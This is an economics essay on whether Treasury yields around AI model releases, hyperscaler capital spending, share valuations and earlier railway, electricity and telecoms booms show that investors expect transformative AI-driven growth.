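The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter window, and much weaker for all releases over the longer one. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought the date of general AI further forward, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the releases by the size of either change gave the same order.) Over the longer window, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.22, which could easily be chance.

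Yields fell around releases that were good news about AI, which is hard to explain by investors expecting less from AI and therefore slower growth. Under the interest-rate formula that Chow and colleagues used, news that AGI is closer should raise yields, whether investors expect abundance or extinction.

It is also odd that yields did not rise around bad news. One possible reason is that the bad news was not very bad. On a second Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases, but also by 0.5 points around the others. Almost all of that increase came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% by autumn 2023.

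### How the estimate changed

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek. It used simple averages and did not sort releases by the news they brought. A second version in September 2025 used medians, which are less sensitive to unusual releases. The last column converts each result into an expected change in yearly consumption growth, assuming γ = 2 in the interest-rate formula.

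| Version | Releases | Fall in yields | Change in expected growth per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | Over 12 basis points | −0.066 points |
| September 2025 | 15 | Over 10 basis points for most series | −0.104 points |
| July 2026 | 30 | Over 10 basis points at some maturities | −0.049 points |

The direction of the effect stayed the same when the sample doubled, but its size is uncertain. In the September version, Andrews and Farboodi found a larger effect in 2023 than in 2024, when it was at best marginally significant. In both 2025 versions, yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases but tended to fall. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected larger moves than usual, sometimes up and sometimes down.

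### What the simplest model implies

To infer beliefs from yields, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. In a model where one person stands for the whole economy, lower expected growth reduces all distant forward rates by the same amount. So does a lower yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Greater uncertainty about growth also reduces forward rates, but its effect compounds over time, so the most distant rates fall most.

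Forward rates starting ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per model release. The slope barely changed, so uncertainty about economic growth seems to have played little part. If lower expected consumption growth explains the whole fall, that growth fell by 0.098/γ percentage points a year, or 0.049 when γ is 2. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explains it all, their yearly probability fell by 0.098 percentage points.

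Around the releases, long-dated ordinary Treasuries rose more in price than TIPS. A fall in the probability of extreme outcomes cannot explain the difference. An ordinary Treasury and a TIPS due in the same year would both become worthless in such an outcome, so making it less likely should raise both prices by the same percentage.

Over 30 releases, the model's estimates add up to implausible totals. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, almost three-quarters of a normal 2% rate. Alternatively, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Unless investors raised their estimates between releases, they would have had to start in 2022 with a probability of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

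### Explanations in which AI is good for growth

In Maresca's model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the main buyers of safe bonds expect to lose from AI, which could explain why yields fall after a release. The paper describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities", which fits a small fall after each release better than a large cumulative one.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which interest rates can fall without AI making anyone worse off. AI makes rich people richer, and they save a larger share of what they have as their wealth grows. Part of that saving goes into safe assets, which pushes interest rates down. Low rates then help keep AI shares expensive and investment high.

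In another explanation, AI makes the government a safer borrower. Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig start from official US budget estimates in their post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programs such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so most of the extra revenue is available to repay lenders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points (or 101, by another calculation in the post).

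In the study of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. If yields move 70 basis points for each 0.1 percentage point change in expected growth, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 percentage points per release. That is far more plausible than the totals from the simplest model, and it doesn't require investors to expect AGI.

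The fiscal explanation assumes that the government keeps the extra revenue. Kung and Paron point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. The Brookings paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* lists other ways the benefit could shrink, including higher pension costs as people live longer, support for displaced workers, and a shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If owners gain at workers' expense, as in Maresca's model, the government's finances would improve less.

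Each explanation predicts something besides lower Treasury yields.

| Explanation | What else should happen around good-news releases | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Forecasts of long-run growth fall | Not tested |
| Owners gain and other savers lose | Households without shares expect to spend less | Not tested; no lasting response in the S&P 500 or Nvidia |
| Rich households save more | Their wealth rises and other households need not expect to lose | Not tested; no lasting response in the S&P 500 or Nvidia |
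| Government debt becomes safer | Treasury yields fall more than company yields, and insurance against a US default gets cheaper | Neither happened clearly |

The share prices are only weak evidence against the second and third explanations, because three of the four developers were private companies when they released these models. A survey asking people with and without shares how much they expect to spend in ten years would better distinguish between those two explanations.

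The evidence on default insurance does not rule out the fiscal explanation either. This insurance pays out if the government defaults, but Kung and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation and a lower term premium. The bond manager PIMCO estimates that a lower term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. Company bonds provide a stronger objection. Their yields fell along with Treasury yields, but if government debt had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened, unless AI news made companies safer by about as much.

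PIMCO also suggests that workers who fear for their jobs are saving more as a precaution. The simplest model's finding on uncertainty does not rule this out, because one person's job can become riskier while the outlook for the whole economy stays the same. In a related model from *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI displacing their own consumption. An AI system wrote that paper, apart from its preface. Andrews and Farboodi note that fear of such a disaster might raise bond and share prices together, but they found no joint rise.

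### Opposite movements after open and closed releases

The four developers in the main sample keep their leading models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, released between late 2022 and August 2025.

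The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. Over all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall and is hard to distinguish from the general trend in some tests, but the difference between the two groups is robust.

This result would remove the implausible totals, since the effects of open and closed models would roughly cancel out. A rise in yields after open releases would also fit Maresca's explanation, because when a developer gives a model away, more of the gain may go to users and less to owners. It fits the fiscal explanation less well, because an open model should also raise growth and tax revenue. Björkegren suggests that yields might rise because open models let more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies then need to borrow.

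However, Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date forward and those that moved it back. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell mainly around good news, though the result was less statistically significant. The two studies disagree about which kind of release matters. Open and closed models also use similar technology, so opposite reactions to them might mean that something other than AI was moving yields.

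### Few events and crowded windows

The study's thirty release dates give much less information than thirty separate experiments would, because the windows around them overlap. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, when a typical trading day was inside almost four of the longer windows. OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week, so the study has almost the same yields and forecast changes for all three. The comparison between open and closed models has a similar problem because OpenAI released an open model on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. No method can reliably separate their effects on a bond yield over the following three weeks.

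A few release dates also coincided with other large events. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into Treasury bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after leaving out any single date. When they left out certain sets of two or three dates, the direction stayed the same but the result was no longer statistically significant. The sample in their first version stopped at the end of 2024, partly to avoid the tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025. The new sample includes them.

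They also compared the releases with Fed meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and the publication of data on inflation, jobs and retail sales. In another check, they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The fall in long-term bond yields around good-news releases remained significant, so no single kind of scheduled event seems to explain it.

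The timing is harder to explain. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when most investors had not seen the model. Some outsiders get early access, but the testing organization METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before the public did, too late to explain a fall that began two or three weeks ahead. Rumors may have reached investors earlier, or yields may have been falling for other reasons.

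Narrower windows are less exposed to other news, and they also show declines. PIMCO looked only at the day of release for 43 dates and found that the five-year real interest rate starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 100 basis points, or a little over two per release. A decline at this horizon seems likely to be genuine, but much of the ten-basis-point fall in the wider windows may be unrelated to AI models.

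### Why yields rose anyway

The same analysis helps to explain how yields could fall around releases even though real yields rose to about 3% in 2026. PIMCO found that the distant real rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period from January 2023 but fell by 100 on release days, so it must have risen by about 200 on other days. Deficits, inflation and central bank policy could easily have outweighed any effect of the releases.

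AI itself may also have raised yields on those other days. Investors learn about the technology from a new model, but they learn how much AI companies need to borrow from a $25 billion bond sale or a larger construction budget. News about the technology could lower yields for any of the reasons above, while news about borrowing raises them. Andrews and Farboodi note that some economists expect AI to raise rates by increasing demand for investment, but their release dates are a poor test of that idea because companies usually announce spending plans with their quarterly results. Their data also end in December 2025, before most of the hyperscalers' borrowing. An event study of spending announcements and large bond sales in 2026 would test the idea more directly.

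## Whether capital spending reveals a belief in transformative growth

Companies' spending may show what they expect from AI more directly than bond yields do. They invest only what they expect to earn back, and earning back hundreds of billions of dollars a year requires enormous AI revenue. Customers could arguably pay that much only if AI made the economy grow much faster. The companies investing also know the technology better than almost anyone, so on this argument, their spending shows that well-informed people expect transformative growth.

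### What one year of spending has to earn

Suppose companies invest $750 billion in one year, close to the hyperscalers' total for 2026. They spend 60% on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last 20, and they want a return of 10% a year. In the first year, the chips lose $90 billion in value and the buildings and power equipment lose $15 billion. A 10% return on the whole investment is another $75 billion. The owners therefore have to earn $180 billion, or 24 cents for each dollar invested, on top of what they pay for electricity and staff.

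As the equipment loses value, the charge falls to $138 billion in the fifth year and to less than $40 billion once only the structures remain. If two-thirds of the money goes to computing hardware, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for an AI campus, the first-year charge is about $188 billion.

Each year of spending adds another charge. The table applies the same assumptions to all the hyperscalers' capital expenditure since 2023, with spending held at $1.1 trillion a year from 2027. Data-center owners receive only part of what customers pay for AI, so the last column is based on the assumption that they receive half.

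| Year | Capital expenditure | Charge on all spending since 2023 | Customer revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | $360 billion | $720 billion |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | $600 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.1 trillion | $810 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.1 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

AI earns $150 billion to $250 billion a year, according to TechRadar's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, so the revenue required for 2026 is three to five times the actual amount. Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose AI revenue, earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from it and are spending around $400 billion between them in 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. These figures overstate the shortfall because much of the equipment bought in 2026 is not yet running, and ordinary cloud customers and advertisers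 pay for some of it.

By 2030 the yearly charge would equal almost 3% of US GDP, if GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars. The customer revenue would be a little under 2% of world output.

### Other estimates of the required revenue

J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *The Price of Progress*, its outlook for 2027, estimates that customers will have to spend about $3 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s for the industry to break even. According to Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحتاج 3 تريليونات دولار سنوياً… مَن سيدفع؟*, the bank expects 129 gigawatts of advanced capacity by 2029, and each gigawatt needs about $11 billion of revenue a year, for a total of almost $1.5 trillion. Developers and software companies also need a gross margin of about 50%, which roughly doubles that total. The bank thinks revenue of about $3.5 trillion is plausible.

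The consultancy Bain estimates the requirement at $6 trillion a year by 2031 and doubts that companies' productivity gains could cover it, according to *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026). In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor David Cahn calculates that one year's construction needs $1.5 trillion of customer revenue over its lifetime. Spread over five years, that is $300 billion a year, similar to what the $750 billion example requires from customers.

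The most pessimistic comparison is from the research firm Gartner, which calculates that data centers need $8.5 trillion of total revenue through 2030 but will receive at most $3.6 trillion (Hong 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion gap in AI investment returns by 2030* reports that this assumes $7.5 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2030 and a 12% return. Gartner therefore seems to expect owners to recover nearly all their money by 2030, although chips bought that year will work until about 2035 and the buildings for much longer. If spending rises steadily to nearly $2 trillion in 2030 and owners recover each asset's cost over its life, they need roughly $5 trillion of revenue by then, which leaves a shortfall of about $1.5 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion.

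LPL Financial (2026) is more optimistic. It finds that consensus forecasts imply a return on invested capital in the mid-teens, provided revenue grows more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses are already growing faster than that.

### Whether this revenue requires faster growth

Software budgets alone could not cover these amounts. The investor Tunguz puts the world market for business software at about $1.4 trillion a year, well below the table's figure of $2.3 trillion for 2030. Advertising would help, but J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects only about $540 billion from it.

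Wages are a much larger source of money. Employers worldwide pay roughly $50 trillion a year for labor, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). J.P. Morgan Private Bank calculates that the $3.5 trillion of revenue it considers plausible equals about 9% of the wages of the world's knowledge workers.

Companies could move that money from wages to AI without much effect on growth. The bank expects them to spend about $2.5 trillion a year on AI. If half of that replaced employees who cost twice as much, about 24 million jobs would be lost over five years, Lebanon24 reports. AI would do $2.5 trillion worth of work for $1.25 trillion. If all the displaced workers found equally productive jobs, world output would rise by the $1.25 trillion saved, or a little over 1%. That would add only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth over the five years. Even if the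 full $3 trillion were new output, annual growth would be about 0.6 points faster.

The effect on growth is much larger if AI costs far less than the work it replaces. Marin Ivezic of Applied Quantum calculates, according to TechRadar, that to earn $2.5 trillion, AI would have to do the work of 250 million people who each cost $100,000. That work would cost $25 trillion, so AI companies would collect only a tenth of its value. If the displaced workers moved to equally productive jobs, world output would rise by more than a fifth.

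The same revenue could therefore come with almost unchanged growth or with a historic acceleration. Competition between developers makes an acceleration more likely because it lowers the price of AI relative to wages, but it also makes the revenue harder to earn.

PIMCO points to a limit on how much companies can save on labor. It estimates that 4.9 billion users paying $20 a month would bring in $1.2 trillion a year, about 4% of US GDP. If that money came entirely from US labor savings, labor's share of national income would have to fall by four percentage points, which is a large fall. But PIMCO is comparing revenue from users around the world with US income alone. Spread across the world, the fall would be closer to one point.

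Adoption may be a greater obstacle than the size of wage budgets. Lebanon24 reports that AI helps with only about 6% of US working hours, and that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the AI spending that the payments company Ramp can observe.

### A model that works back from spending to growth

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a model to estimate how much growth the spending implies. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

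Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where z is productivity, K is capital and α is the share of income that goes to capital, which they set at one-third. A company invests until one more dollar of capital earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return, which for AI are 25% and 15% a year. The capital it wants is then proportional to productivity. If a data center becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as many.

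The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they owned about $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. The productivity increase that would justify this spending is

(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The numerator is the capital the companies have bought or still own, relative to what they started with. The denominator is the new, larger stock plus three years of replacements for it. AI productivity therefore has to rise to 2.7 times its old level for the companies to break even.

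Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26% of extra GDP, but only the first row comes from capital spending. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest uncertainty and because forecasts of AGI vary widely. The spending implies about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expects (a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years), but far below the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues considered.

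Some of the 2022 spending in the first row paid for things like Amazon's warehouses, but excluding it hardly changes the estimated effect on GDP. If only half of the spending was for AI, the same formula gives a productivity increase of about 4.4 times, but in a sector half as large. The estimate is more sensitive to capital's share of income. If data centers and chips earn half of the AI sector's income instead of a third, the same spending implies about a third less extra output.

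In this model, rapid expected growth does not have to raise interest rates much. If investors are moderately cautious, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return they require from shares rises by about three points. Safer government debt could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in interest rates, and is one possible explanation for the fall in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found.

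### How much a belief in full automation would justify

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, points the other way. It links investment in computing to the share of work that AI can do, and that share to economic output, part of which pays for more computing. In the model, a planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho report that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year was about a sixtieth as much. The planner spends so much because AI would eventually do most of the work that employers now pay $50 trillion a year for, and reaching that point even a year sooner is worth trillions of dollars.

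If investors were confident of full automation, they would presumably spend much more than they do. Potlogea and Ho instead conclude that the world may be investing too little. They suggest that developers cannot capture all the benefits of their research, that investors may fear regulation or taxes, and that physical work will also require robots. When they gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and also allowed for benefits that developers cannot capture, the planner's investment fell only to about 15% of world output.

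However, this pessimistic case still involves very fast growth, which can exceed 20% a year in the model once AI does 30% of tasks. The test therefore provides little information about investors who expect AI to be merely a very good business. The model's planner also faces no rivals, market prices or interest rates, and cannot go bankrupt. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The comparison is good evidence that companies are not acting on a confident belief that full automation is imminent, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 10% or 20% chance.

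### Other reasons to spend

Companies may spend on AI to protect the profits they already have. Suppose two companies each earn $30 billion a year. An AI system costs $10 billion a year and takes $20 billion of profit from a rival without one, but it brings no new money into the industry. The table shows one company's yearly profit.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | $40 billion | $20 billion |
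| Company does not build | $30 billion | $10 billion |

Each company earns more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and earn $20 billion, although they would earn $30 billion if neither did. An observer who assumed the spending had to create new revenue would infer growth that neither company expects.

Wachter and Wachter also consider the possibility that several companies may each invest as if they will win most of the market. They repeat their calculation for each company as though it alone would survive, and still find that productivity has to double at Amazon and rise sixfold at Oracle. This addresses the concern that companies overestimate their chances of winning, but not the defensive motive, because a company can recover defensive spending from existing profits.

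Spending to defend existing profits is worthwhile only up to the amount of profit at risk. If the hyperscalers invest $1.1 trillion a year from 2027, the yearly charge on their equipment will exceed $778 billion by 2028, which is more than the operating cash flow Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026. Unless their existing businesses have grown a lot by then, the companies will need substantial new revenue to justify the spending. Defense therefore explains the spending up to 2026 better than it explains the spending forecast for later years.

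A company might also build to keep an option open. Suppose a site costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of being worth $60 billion, but is otherwise worth $4 billion. Its average value is $15.2 billion, so it is worth building even though it will probably lose money. Spending can therefore reflect a belief in a small chance of enormous success.

Founders with voting control can pursue such bets for longer than other managers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who dislike its spending cannot remove him. But Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder and are spending more than Meta, so founders' control cannot be the main reason for the spending.

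Managers may also imitate one another, because a manager who misses a boom alone looks worse than one who joins in a common mistake. Investors encouraged this for about three years by treating AI spending as an investment in the future, according to The Business Times. They became more skeptical in October 2026. Forecasts of 2027 capital spending have not fallen much since, which suggests that companies were not spending mainly to please investors, though they had already committed to many of the projects.

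### What share prices add

Wachter and Wachter also use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. If investors want a return of about 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter use 7% as the AI sector's long-run growth rate, with the whole economy's growth approaching that rate as AI's share of output rises.

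That figure depends heavily on the assumed 8%. If investors would accept 6%, the same prices imply growth of only 5%. The dividend yield also leaves out buybacks, another way companies return money to shareholders, and including them would lower the implied growth rate further. Chow and colleagues called it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices.

High prices for AI shares may even reflect fear of AI progress. In Chen's model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by 20%. The household will pay extra for AI shares because they pay most when it is poorest, much like insurance against losing a job.

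If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends and other shares at 13.3. With a 0.1% chance, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8. Much of the high price of AI shares comes from the expected harm to the household. If the household kept its full share of consumption after the leap, the model's formula would give AI shares a ratio of only about nine, because the household would be richer and value the extra dividends less.

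The model explains why AI shares might cost more than other shares, but not why the whole market is expensive, since the ratios it produces are far below 94. It also requires listed companies to receive much of the gain from AI. If the winners are private companies or companies that do not yet exist, listed shares provide little insurance. Extinction risk weakens the effect too, because insurance is worthless to someone who does not survive. Even so, investors who buy AI shares as insurance must take transformative AI seriously, so high share prices could reflect a belief in it without any optimism about investors' own prospects.

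### What insiders and outsiders expect

The heads of AI companies make much bolder forecasts than their spending implies. Wachter and Wachter quote Elon Musk as saying in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which requires growth of 12% to 15% a year. They also calculate that Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2028 would add $52 trillion a year to output if it meant 300 million extra workers, each as productive as an average knowledge worker. That is well beyond the fastest scenario in their model.

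Outside forecasters disagree widely. In March 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was about 2028, down from about 2060 four years earlier. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. These forecasts are about AI's abilities rather than economic growth. J.P. Morgan Private Bank, which is confident that AI will be transformational, expects the US economy to grow by only 1.5% to 2% in 2027.

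Insiders know more than outsiders about unreleased models and customers' orders, but they have no similar advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will reorganize their work, or how governments will respond. Insiders also have a reason to sound optimistic, since Musk's SpaceX and Amodei's Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026.

Anthropic's plans are more modest than its chief executive's prediction. Its projected 2028 revenue is less than 0.4% of the $52 trillion, and its yearly computing commitments are smaller still. The contracts do not prove that Amodei privately expects less than he predicts, because a developer might capture only a small part of the value it creates, and could go bankrupt if it ordered enough computing for the boldest forecast two years too early. But they are more reliable evidence than interviews of how much Anthropic will risk on its expectations,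 because it will have to pay for most of that computing even if he is wrong.

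## Whether investment booms have come before faster growth

AI spending could predict faster growth even if the companies are building for other reasons, such as protecting their existing profits. Economists call a statistic a leading indicator if it regularly changes before the thing it predicts. Building permits are a leading indicator of housing construction because builders need a permit before they start work.

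To be a leading indicator of growth, AI spending would have to rise before growth does, and rise less, or less often, before disappointments. Suppose a new technology normally has a 20% chance of speeding up growth. If investment booms came before 80% of accelerations and 40% of disappointments, where the technology doesn't speed up growth, seeing a boom would raise that chance to 33%. If booms came before 80% of both, the chance would stay at 20%.

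### Railways, electricity and telecoms

The table compares three earlier booms. Only the British figure is a peak. The American ones are yearly averages from Van Nieuwerburgh's study.

| Boom | Investment relative to GDP | Main financing | Investors' returns | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Nearly 7% in 1847 | Shares paid for in installments, some loans | Shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | GDP growth of 2% to 2.5% a year, much as before |
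| US electrification, to the 1920s | 0.5% a year | Utility bonds and shares, later through holding companies | Utility shares fell almost 90% from 1929 to 1932 | Factory productivity grew about 5% a year in the 1920s |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | 1.1% a year | Bonds, bank loans, credit from suppliers | Nasdaq index fell 78% | Productivity grew nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2005, then 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 |

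The British investment figure comes from the economic historian Brian Mitchell's 1964 estimates, and the figure for the fall in railway shares comes from William Quinn and John Turner's *Boom and Bust* (2020). American utility shares fell no further than the rest of the market in the Depression, so their losses are poor evidence about electricity itself.

British growth did not accelerate after the railway boom, but steam power's contribution to productivity growth increased. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1830 to 1850 and about 0.4 points from 1850 to 1870, when James Watt's improved engine was already more than 80 years old.

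Electricity also took decades to raise productivity substantially. Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. They took about two more decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a large steam engine with a large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose much more once factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines to suit the flow of work.

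The telecoms boom fits this pattern less well. US productivity growth picked up around 1995, before telecoms investment peaked in 2000, and slowed after 2005, just as people were starting to use the new networks heavily. Investment and growth rose together, so the investment was little help in predicting the growth.

The amount spent is also a poor guide to the later effect. Van Nieuwerburgh puts spending on canals at 0.66% of GDP a year, more than spending on electrification, which did far more for productivity. Growth did not speed up after some booms. Bank of America compared the AI buildout with the oil boom of the 1970s and the shale boom of the 2010s, according to *Größer als der 70er-Ölboom* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net. US productivity grew slowly after the oil boom and during the shale boom. Nobody expected oil wells to transform the economy, so these are not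 close parallels to AI, but they show that heavy investment alone is a weak sign of faster growth to come.

Historians also tend to study technologies that succeeded. A fair test would need a list of all large investments in new technology, including failures that nobody wrote much about, and no such list exists.

### When the technology mattered and investors lost

Investors have often been right about a technology and still lost money. Swedroe (2026), in *Risks to AI Capex from Overestimating Demand*, attributes this to building too much, too fast, for the revenue available. American railroads grew from about 30,000 miles of track in 1860 to about 200,000 by 1900, financed mostly by bonds. Overbuilding contributed to the financial panics of 1873 and 1893, and a large share of the mileage went into receivership in the 1893 panic. The earlier canal boom left several states unable to pay the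 debts they had taken on to fund it.

When a railway goes bankrupt, its ownership changes but the track remains. Suppose a line costs £100 to build and earns £4 a year instead of the £8 investors expected. Buyers who want an 8% return will pay only £50 for it, so the original investors lose half their money. The trains still run, and passengers and factories benefit as much as before.

In the telecoms bust, equipment suppliers were no safer than network companies. The network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, and shares in Nortel and Lucent, which sold them equipment and lent customers money to buy it, lost about 99% of their value. The British politician Chi Onwurah was then an engineer at a company that made equipment to increase the capacity of internet networks. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah (2026) recalls that the company told investors it was selling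 shovels in a gold rush, and then collapsed.

The survivors could use the fiber-optic cable for decades. An AI bust would leave less behind, because about two-thirds of the cost of a data center is computing hardware that may be worth little after five years. Later users could reuse the buildings and power connections, but they would have to buy new chips. Society kept the benefits of the railways despite their investors' mistakes, but it would keep only some of the benefits of AI infrastructure.

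### How the AI buildout compares with telecoms

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report compared the hyperscalers' total capital spending and debt issuance since 2020 with those of telecoms companies in the boom from 1995. The hyperscalers had not yet overtaken the telecoms companies, but Fed governor Michael Barr said "they may do so soon", according to Asianet Newsable. The most important difference between the two booms is how much the companies needed to borrow, and that difference is shrinking. According to 樊's summary of the report, strong cash flow reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow for a similar level of investment, at least until 2026.

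By another measure, AI is already ahead of the telecoms boom, as Furman (2026) notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He puts US spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment in them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. But that figure includes ordinary computers and network equipment that companies would have bought anyway. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that the same kinds of spending averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024, so the boom has added about 1.2 percentage points. Bank of America also finds an increase of 1.2 points since 2020, compared with 1.5 points over an equally long part of the 1990s technology boom.

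Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that the AI buildout will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* gives 2.2% for American railroads in the late 1800s, the next most expensive buildout. To reach the AI figure, companies would have to complete 183 gigawatts of new capacity, when only about 57 gigawatts exist now. If AI helped the economy grow by 4% a year after inflation, the same buildout would take only about 3% of GDP. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) adds that some earlier booms lasted much longer, which gave the economy more time to adjust.

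### Why growth may lag behind investment

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes this pattern and names it after its shape on a graph. Companies have to retrain staff, redesign their procedures and organize their data before they can use the technology well. National statistics mostly do not count the value this work creates as output.

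An insurer with 100 clerks might assign five of them to redesign its claims process to use AI. It would then process 5% fewer claims with the same staff, so its measured productivity would fall by 5%. Later, the five would return to their old work and the new process would let everyone handle more claims. Measured productivity would then jump, but part of the jump would be the return on the redesign work, which nobody had counted as output.

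For the whole economy, the error in measured growth is roughly

true growth − measured growth = (i × growth of I) − (k × growth of K)

where I is uncounted investment of this kind and K is the stock of know-how it has built up. The weight i is the value of the investment relative to output, and k is the share of income that the know-how earns. If i is 2% and the investment grows by 30% a year, while k is 1% and the know-how grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. If the investment later stops growing but k has risen to 5% and the know-how still grows by 10%, the figures overstate growth by 0.5 points.

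Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied this method to computer hardware and software and found that, by the end of 2017, the level of US productivity was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Much of this work can therefore go unmeasured for a long time in a growing economy.

Under the J-curve, productivity can be weak before it accelerates, but it would also be weak if the technology failed. One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether other statistics show companies investing in reorganizing around AI. Klein reports that business investment in software has grown no faster than before ChatGPT. If companies were already reorganizing on a large scale, some of the cost would probably appear there, though most retraining costs would not. So far, the evidence for large hidden investment in using AI is much weaker than the evidence for large investment in data centers.

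### Why technology shares can rise and fall without irrationality

Share prices alone do not show whether an investment boom was followed by faster growth, because a technology's shares can crash while the technology is succeeding. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2009) explains such crashes without assuming that investors make mistakes.

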